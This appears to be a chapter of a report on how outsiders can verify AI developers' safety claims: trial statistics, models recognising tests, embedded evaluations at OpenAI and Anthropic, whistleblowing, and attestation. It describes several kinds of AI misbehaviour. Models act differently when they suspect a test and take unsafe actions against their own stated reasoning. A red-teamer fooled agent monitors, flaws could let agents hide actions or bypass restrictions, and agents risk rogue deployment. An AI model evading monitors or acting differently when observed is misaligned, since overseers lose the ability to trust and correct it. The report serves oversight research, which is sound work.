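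A model's behaviour sometimes changes under the same name. During the study in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a Claude model began refusing two veterinary questions it had previously answered. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model identifier. Two questions are not much evidence, and the cause is unclear, but testing only when a new release was announced would have missed the change.

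### How many trials does a safety test need?

If a model gave forbidden help in 1% of attempts, a tester who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 4.9% chance of seeing only refusals (0.99^300). A tester who does see 300 straight refusals can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. Larch's developer accepts at most 5 successful attacks in 1,000, so 300 trials without a failure would be too few to confirm that Larch is within the limit, and the tester would need about 600.

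Comparing two versions usually takes many more trials, because both measurements are uncertain. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test (one that looks for a change in either direction), the number of trials per version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two failure rates. For rates of 1% and 2%, this is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials per version. A larger change is much cheaper to find. Larch's old filter missed 2% of harmful requests and the new one misses 8%, so about 200 requests per version would be enough, as long as the tester could see which ones the filter had blocked.

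Many published benchmarks are too small to reliably detect a small change in failure rate between two versions of a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the chance that each of eight benchmarks would detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. The chance ranges from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100, and raising it to 80% would take 4,670 prompts per version. Some of these benchmarks are large enough to set an upper limit on a single model's failure rate, which is easier.

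These calculations assume independent trials, which a tester cannot get just by repeating a few prompts. If a model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, 30 prompts sent ten times each count as only 30 trials, and a clean run gives an upper limit of about 9.5% instead of 1%. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a test with 10 prompts seemed to show refusals falling by 10 percentage points over successive checkpoints. The researchers' larger test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so they did not claim that safety had declined or that it had not. They concluded that a better test would need more prompts, not more samples of each.

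A tester who finds no significant difference can easily mistake this for evidence of safety. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares two rules for approving an update. In one simulation, the new model was slightly worse than the tolerated limit in one of 32 categories and better in all the others, with 512 observations in each category. A rule that blocked updates only for statistically significant harm approved the new model in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence that no category had declined beyond the limit approved it in 2.6%. However, the stricter rule also rejects more safe updates as the number of categories grows.

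Some dangerous behaviour is too rare for either rule. An outsider would need about 300,000 trials without a catastrophic action just to rule out a rate of one in 100,000 requests.

### Models and versions that testers cannot reach

Public tests cannot cover a model that only the developer's staff can use, such as the unfiltered version of Larch. Testing such a model requires internal access.

Testers of a public model may not get the same version as other users. For example, a tester outside OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update would not have seen the update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers' APIs and found that none of the developers disclosed how they routed requests. Seven of the developers also ran a chatbot, and none of those seven said which dated version of a model the chatbot was using at a given time.

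A change is much harder to detect when it affects only some requests. If only one in ten requests went through Larch's new filter, the overall miss rate would rise from 2% to 2.6%. The tester would need about 9,800 requests per version instead of 200.

Abraham and Bucknall also found that outsiders could not verify that any of the nine companies was serving the model described in its published safety evaluation. That would take technical proof of which weights are running. Six of the nine had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly do so by banning competing uses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a ban, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. An independent safety tester might never lose access this way, but would have little protection if it happened.

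### When the model recognises the test

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

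*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well during a test because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. The breaches by Claude models may be an example of the second case.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode where a test was suspected, a model wrote that the "correct" response to a simulated test might be to refuse a dangerous pour, then poured anyway. *SayDo* found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes.

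Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence about cause, but their results conflict. When Anthropic changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to suppress its remarks about being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

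When a test is repeated, a change in how often the model recognises it can be worse than a constant bias. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but only 2% of cases in which it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the trials in January, it will misbehave in 8.4% of them. If the July version recognises 70%, it will misbehave in only 4.4%. The model would appear almost twice as safe, although its behaviour towards ordinary users had not changed. This could happen if questions from a fixed benchmark entered later training data. Testers therefore have to replace some prompts over time, which makes the results harder to compare. A prompt containing only the letter "x" probably avoids this problem because it looks nothing like a safety test, but it provides no direct evidence about safety.

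*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It cites a case Anthropic disclosed, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

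## What can evaluators and employees inside a company reveal?

Evaluators are more likely to notice that a model has recognised a test if the developer lets them read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a motive to underperform. The model understood that high scores might block its release or lead to training that removed some of its knowledge, but it answered correctly anyway. Apollo also read the reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, which the answers alone would not have shown. It found no such signs in the comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

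A developer can also give outsiders access to its training records, unreleased models, internal messages and staff. If the developer wrongly reports no safety-relevant change, how much this access helps depends partly on whether it missed the change, misjudged it or hid it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe one system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of existing practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could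 rule out materially significant deception by the company.

The times in the table come from recent exercises that seem roughly comparable in depth. The costs are rough estimates that assume $30,000 a month for each evaluator and leave out computing and the developer's staff time.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Time and labour cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
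| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with some non-public information | High | Days to weeks; $60,000 for four people over two weeks | Changes elsewhere in the company; false answers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering company-level risks | Lower | Months; $720,000 for six people over four months | Facts the company hides well |
| AAL-3 | Wider access to systems and internal processes | Low | No basis for an estimate yet | Some deliberate deception |
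| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out material deception | Very low | No basis for an estimate yet | Dangers that neither the company nor the auditor has noticed |

Even evaluations at the bottom of this scale often get too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

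Even if an auditor could rule out deception, a report of no problems could still be wrong, because honest managers may not know about a problem, as at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Reaching the top level would probably require technical evidence, such as compute accounting and hardware attestation, that doesn't depend on records the company could edit.

### When a finding lapses

Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse when a key assumption fails. Auditors would check for this through periodic assessments, reviews after major events and continuous monitoring.

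Suppose the January finding on Larch, the hypothetical model, holds only while the weights stay the same, the filter misses at most 3% of harmful requests, and nobody uses the model without the filter. Software could compare the weights with the January copy every day. The auditor could test the filter with 200 harmful requests a day and raise an alarm if it missed 10 or more. The original filter, which misses 2%, would cause a false alarm about three times a year. The March filter, which misses 8%, would trigger the alarm on its first day about 96% of the time. The developer would have to let the auditor see which requests the filter blocked, but nobody at the company would have to decide whether the new filter was a material change.

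Continuous monitoring therefore works well when a developer misses or misjudges a change of this kind. It would not have helped with the approval rule that the company dropped in May unless the auditor could also watch the record of approvals. Without that access, the auditor would probably have found out at the next periodic assessment in July.

Reviews triggered by events work only if the auditor knows the event has happened. Everybody can see a public release, but when Larch's developer gave 300 engineers an unfiltered version in April, an auditor would have heard about it only from the company or from someone inside it. The arrangement would then depend on the same self-report it was meant to check. A partial solution is to make the finding lapse when information stops arriving, so that a developer could not keep a January finding in force by saying nothing.

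### Four companies, one report

In early 2026, METR tested a way to assess whole companies periodically, independently of product releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.

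METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust against the company's efforts to find it or shut it down.

Some of the evidence was still only the companies' word. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) lists the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such a statement can be true and still omit an accident, such as the configuration errors that led Anthropic to train on some models' reasoning.

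A METR researcher also spent several weeks working inside Anthropic, in a separate project that an Anthropic employee had initiated. The researcher played a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR cautioned that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a current model, which has to reason in writing about hard tasks, would find it very hard to do the same. Anthropic could truthfully have told an evaluator that it monitored its agents, but the exercise gave METR an idea of how well the monitoring worked, which an evaluator needs to know when the company may have overlooked a weakness.

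METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could use in the public report, published on 19 May. The companies saw a draft a week earlier but had no right to approve it. METR therefore had more independence than in November 2025, when its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed OpenAI's approval. METR also stated that the public report disclosed any redactions that were important to its conclusions.

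That statement is useful, but it covers only the redactions that METR thought important. METR acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Any company could also leave without public notice before it approved the use of its information. A company with a serious problem would have the most reason to do so, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The report is therefore much better evidence against honest mistakes at the four companies than against concealment.

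METR's assessment was also 64 days out of date when it was published. On 12 May, a week before publication, an OpenAI agent left the first note on what became the agents' message board. METR had warned that it expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop in the coming months, but its assessment ended in March and so could not have included the note.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR lists one later risk assessment exercise, covering August to October 2026. It involved only Anthropic and a narrower question, whether AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and received data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models.

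METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share.

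Internal access measurably changed the estimate of acceleration. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October, so no test of Anthropic's public products could have included them.

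In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic claimed that AI had caused no sustained doubling of the pace of development. Few readers of the card would have expected METR's central estimate to be about 2 six weeks later, in November. The new estimate does not strictly contradict the claim, because its range includes values well below 2.

METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, along with other internal data, which let it compare the public version with the evidence behind it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

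It is unclear which kind of reporting failure this was. Anthropic may have misjudged the evidence, since its co-founder Sam McCandlish says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and regarded the causes of the acceleration as commercially sensitive, so it had reasons to publish less than it knew. The understatement matters because the pace of progress helps determine whether Anthropic has crossed its own safety thresholds. Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' report, thought the company had already crossed the one for "dramatic acceleration".

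Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about. The argument is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR has less reason than Anthropic to understate the acceleration. METR could tell readers in May that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions, but in November it had to tell them that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed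 its conclusions about risk.

### OpenAI's summer visitors

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It first offered them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Access to every log is therefore not enough if evaluators have less than a week to read them.

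The second exercise was a pilot for embedded evaluations. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and supplied devices that never left the building.

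The pilot's embedded evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring, and another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI apparently did not know about these flaws, so it could hardly have included them in a self-report. The pilot is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find vulnerabilities that a developer has missed.

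The pilot did much less to keep the public informed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so readers again have only OpenAI's account of the state of the system after August.

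### The November agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of the two earlier exercises. It draws on the announcements quoted by thezvi and on press accounts, including Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

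| Evaluator and company | Scope and length | What the company may withhold or redact | What the public gets | Reporting failure it addresses best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Acceleration of AI development; 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Redacted report | Misjudged change |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents; 3 weeks | Sensitive information | Broad summary; only OpenAI is known to have received the full report | Missed weakness |
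| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer; 6 people for 4 months | Material that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or valuable intellectual property | Two reports, with redactions explained | Missed or misjudged change in behaviour |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training; length not stated | Not stated | Selected findings; main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Missed change in behaviour |
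| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; length not stated | Access subject to agreement | Findings after redaction | Missed change in behaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of tests for misalignment after training; 6 weeks | Access subject to prior approval | Findings, except results about internal-only models | Misjudged evidence |

Apollo has the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can study training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI.

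Apollo Research had already argued that outsiders should assess whole training runs, because tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to find a model that hides its aims. Such an assessment covers the rewards that shaped the model and how the developer responded to warning signs. It could reveal a dangerous habit that training later taught the model to conceal, and whether staff noticed the habit and decided it didn't matter.

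METR can choose its own priorities within the selected run, and its access to monitoring records should help it find behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still has no agreed scope. Transluce is due to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how test results affect decisions to release models. Of these assessments, Transluce's would come closest to examining how a company decides that a change is immaterial.

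None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. If Larch's developer had made the same agreements, all four could do excellent work without discovering that the developer no longer required two people to approve edits to the filter. They might also miss a switch to a cheaper filter, since they focus on the models and on how OpenAI monitors them.

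### Who pays, and who else is a client?

METR takes no payment, but says its free access to models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. It is unclear what, if anything, OpenAI pays the other three assessors.

Goodfire has the most complicated position. OpenAI reportedly discussed buying it for more than $5 billion over the summer, but Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*. Goodfire may be very good at helping OpenAI notice problems, but it is a weak check on what OpenAI tells the public, because it hopes to sell OpenAI its technology and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

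In September, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. This arrangement may be broader than any of OpenAI's agreements, but NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic that involves promoting Anthropic's products to companies. Neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is a reason to take such ties seriously, even when the individual evaluators are honest.

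### OpenAI's reasons for limiting access

OpenAI says that it wants to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors get some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also presents the programme as a way to meet its White House Accord commitments.

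Developers also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. This is reasonable, since METR finished eleven weeks at Anthropic less than three weeks before signing with OpenAI. The concern justifies company-owned laptops and strict confidentiality agreements. It is a weaker reason for developers to choose which employees an evaluator may question, because an evaluator who is allowed to read source code already knows much that a competitor would want.

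Apollo accepted limits but obtained some protection against their misuse. OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it was unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, a freedom METR and Redwood lacked in the summer pilot. Apollo can also report when OpenAI declines to confirm an employee's account. This helps readers see where to be careful, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI is hiding anything.

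METR had asked in October for more access, ideally the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets while losing less scrutiny. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and AI systems could summarise what is too sensitive to share directly. Boards and some regulators could receive the full report while the public got a redacted one. A director independent of OpenAI's management would then see what management had removed from the public version.

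### What employees can add

Evaluators often need employees to tell them where to look. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees and five of them, all in the 25-person filter team, know that the new filter misses more harmful requests. An evaluator who interviewed 20 employees at random would have about a 95% chance of missing all five. If the evaluator knew to choose the 20 from the filter team, that chance would fall to about 1 in 53,000. But if the company drew up the list of interviewees and left the five out, even interviewing everyone on the list would not reach them.

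Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can ask OpenAI to approve more people, but it has to know whom to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might have been especially useful in June 2026, when different teams at OpenAI each knew part of what its agents were doing. An evaluator who could search the messages for the name of the affected server might have connected what the teams knew before the company did.

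Employees are less reliable when they estimate something they can't observe directly. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. If AI made half the work behind a new model 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the total speed-up would be only about 1.8 times (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

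If staff exaggerated by the same factor in both polls, an evaluator might still learn something from the doubling between them. Answers to questions about specific events are more reliable. An engineer who can't estimate the company's productivity can still say whether two people approved last Tuesday's edit to the filter.

### Protected reporting and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees are also one of the few sources that can expose deliberate concealment, but they take a personal risk when they speak. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* observed in September 2025 that, after legislators removed third-party audits from California's bill, catching a developer that broke its safety commitments would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

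SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who knew that an executive had given an evaluator a false report about Larch's filter might qualify for protection, because the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who only thought the filter was getting worse would have a weaker case. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who reports to one of them can't count on being protected.

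This gap matters in practice at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers before it announced the November agreements. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration.

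The researchers have publicly focused on how OpenAI treats evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI was quietly walking back Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised. Their criticism is consistent with the published terms, but it does not show whether they broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint about how they handled information while also giving evaluators too little access. It remains unclear what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI's agreements with the investigators allowed it.

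The dismissals may discourage other employees either way. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow have good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible, especially if the evaluator must inform OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Published rules on what staff may share and a confidential way to contact the evaluator would reduce this problem without removing OpenAI's right to protect its secrets.

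Courts can compel a company to disclose information that evaluators have to negotiate for. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case proceeds, the state will be able to demand internal documents and question employees under oath without OpenAI's approval. But it will be investigating events that are already months old, and a trial could take years.

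## Can technical records replace the developer's word?

The internal documents that California could demand from OpenAI would still be OpenAI's own records. A company can keep records carelessly, edit them later or leave things out, and a reader may not be able to tell. Cryptography and special features of modern chips make some of these faults detectable, often without revealing the model.

### What each tool can prove

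A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file using a public formula. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore give an evaluator the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. If a later hash matches, the weights are identical, which the evaluator could not establish by comparing the model's answers. If it differs, the evaluator learns only that something has changed, not whether it was one step of training, a harmless conversion to another file format or a completely new model.

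In an append-only log, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Someone outside the company has to keep copies of the latest hash, because otherwise the developer could rewrite the whole chain without being detected. The log can then show that nobody has changed an entry since the hash was copied, but not that the entry was true when it was written.

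Hardware attestation is evidence of which software a machine is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Usually the software runs in an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's owner can't read it. The evaluator has to trust the manufacturer and know which software produces which hash. Ideally anyone can rebuild the software from public code and get an identical file.

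A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer can then calculate a proof that those weights produced a given answer to a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

Compute accounting compares the training a developer has declared with the computing its chips could have done. The table shows how each tool applies to Larch.

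| Tool | What it could reveal | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | February's new weights | The evaluator can get a hash of the weights actually in use |
| Append-only log | An approval for a filter edit that someone added or altered afterwards | An outsider holds earlier copies of the latest hash |
| Hardware attestation | March's cheaper filter | The filter is among the files the machine hashes |
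| Zero-knowledge proof | Another model answering in Larch's place | The developer has to prove the answers in question |
| Compute accounting | A large, undeclared training run | Outsiders know how many chips the developer has and how heavily it uses them |

### From the January test to the July check

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine hashes, a public log and attestation in one protocol. Their version covers the model and the test. For Larch, it would also have to cover the filter, the system prompt and the settings, and would work like this:

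1. In January, an enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It creates a new encryption key and issues a signed report containing the key and the software's hashes.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the report. The developer then encrypts Larch's weights, filter, prompt and settings so that only the enclave can read them, and the evaluator does the same with the test.
3. The enclave hashes everything it has received and runs the test. It signs a statement linking the hashes to the result, 1 successful attack in 1,000, and publishes the statement in the log.
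4. In July, the enclave that serves customers fetches this statement and hashes the files the developer has loaded. If any hash differs, it stops.
5. The evaluator sends a request with a nonce, a random number used only once. The signed reply must contain both the nonce and the January hashes, so the developer can't reuse an old reply.

February's weights and March's filter would both fail at the fourth step. Like continuous monitoring, this check would work even if the company did not notice or report the change. However, an improved filter would also fail, and developers such as Anthropic have planned to update their filters regularly. Unless the evaluator had a quick way to approve new hashes, the developer would have a reason to abandon the scheme.

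### Where a change could escape

The filter might run on a separate machine that the scheme doesn't cover, or the system might read one of its settings after taking the hashes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the second weakness in enclaves that Meta built so AI could summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. The system loaded a configuration file after taking its hashes, and a malicious insider could have used the file to run extra code while the attestation still passed.

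Larch's developer might use a file like this to store the score at which the filter blocks a request. An engineer could raise that score to reduce complaints, without meaning to deceive anyone, and every hash would still match.

The auditors also found that Meta's attestations contained no nonce, so an attacker who had broken into an enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely. They found 28 issues in total, eight of them severe. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits regards these as faults in the implementation, not in the basic idea. But a passing attestation would not have revealed them, and finding them took a detailed outside audit.

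A developer could also attest one model and send some requests to another. If a random tenth of requests went to the second model, an evaluator who sent 20 would have an 88% chance of reaching it at least once (1 − 0.9^20). The chance would be zero if the developer identified the evaluator's account and sent all its requests to the attested model. Attaching an attestation to every customer's reply would make this selective routing harder, as long as some customers checked.

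April's change would be the easiest to miss. The 300 engineers who used Larch without its filter could have run it on a server outside the scheme. That server would not fail the check, because nobody would request an attestation from it.

### True, complete and relevant

The records the evaluator saw in April could all have had integrity, meaning that they were true and unaltered, but they would still have been incomplete. Hashes, logs, attestation and proofs mainly protect integrity. To find out what is missing, an evaluator needs to start with something the developer can't easily leave out, such as the number of chips in a building.

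Compute accounting compares the amount of computation a developer's chips could have done with the amount the developer declares. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Over 90 days, at 40% of their maximum speed, they would do about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the developer's declared training and customer requests add up to only 2 × 10^25, the evaluator should ask about the rest. But if the chips could have run at 35% to 45% of their maximum speed, the total could be between 2.7 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^25. A round of fine-tuning that used 10^22 operations, as Larch's might have in February, would be far too small to detect. The method is therefore better at finding a secret new model than a small change to an existing one.

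Physical measurements could make the accounts harder to falsify. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes early work on using chips' power draw to distinguish broad kinds of computing. It also mentions a proposal to make chips prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it, which would limit what else they could be running. Power readings are coarse, so they reveal few trade secrets, but they also would not show whether someone had changed a filter.

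Even a true and complete record may not show whether a change matters for safety. June's prompting technique made Larch's January finding wrong without changing any files, so all the hashes would still have matched. A perfect log of Anthropic's training would have included the configuration errors that exposed some models' reasoning to training, but someone would still have had to recognise them as errors.

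### Attested evaluations so far

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first practical test across two organisations, a tiny pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The pilot used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's secret questions.

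Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that went to transferring the files, running the model and returning the results. The pilot showed that two organisations could approve the same code and share a log of their actions. It did not test whether the method would work for a model thousands of times larger, or whether either side would trust it with real secrets.

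Schnabl and colleagues tested their protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Their cloud enclaves had no graphics chips, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. They emphasise a lower overhead of 21.7 times, which compares ordinary processors with graphics chips and leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. They expect the overhead to fall to about 5 times on graphics chips that support enclaves.

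They also had to quantize the model to 4 bits. Partly because of the lower precision, the 4-bit version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version. Their protocol can prove that the 4-bit version came from the 16-bit one, so a developer could submit the 4-bit version for testing and deploy the other. Even with a valid proof, a dangerous ability might be weaker in the version that the evaluator tested.

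Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outsiders had tested a proprietary Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. The evaluators were AVERI, an auditing institute with which Brundage is affiliated, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The 2024 pilot did not meet this standard because both sides used public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

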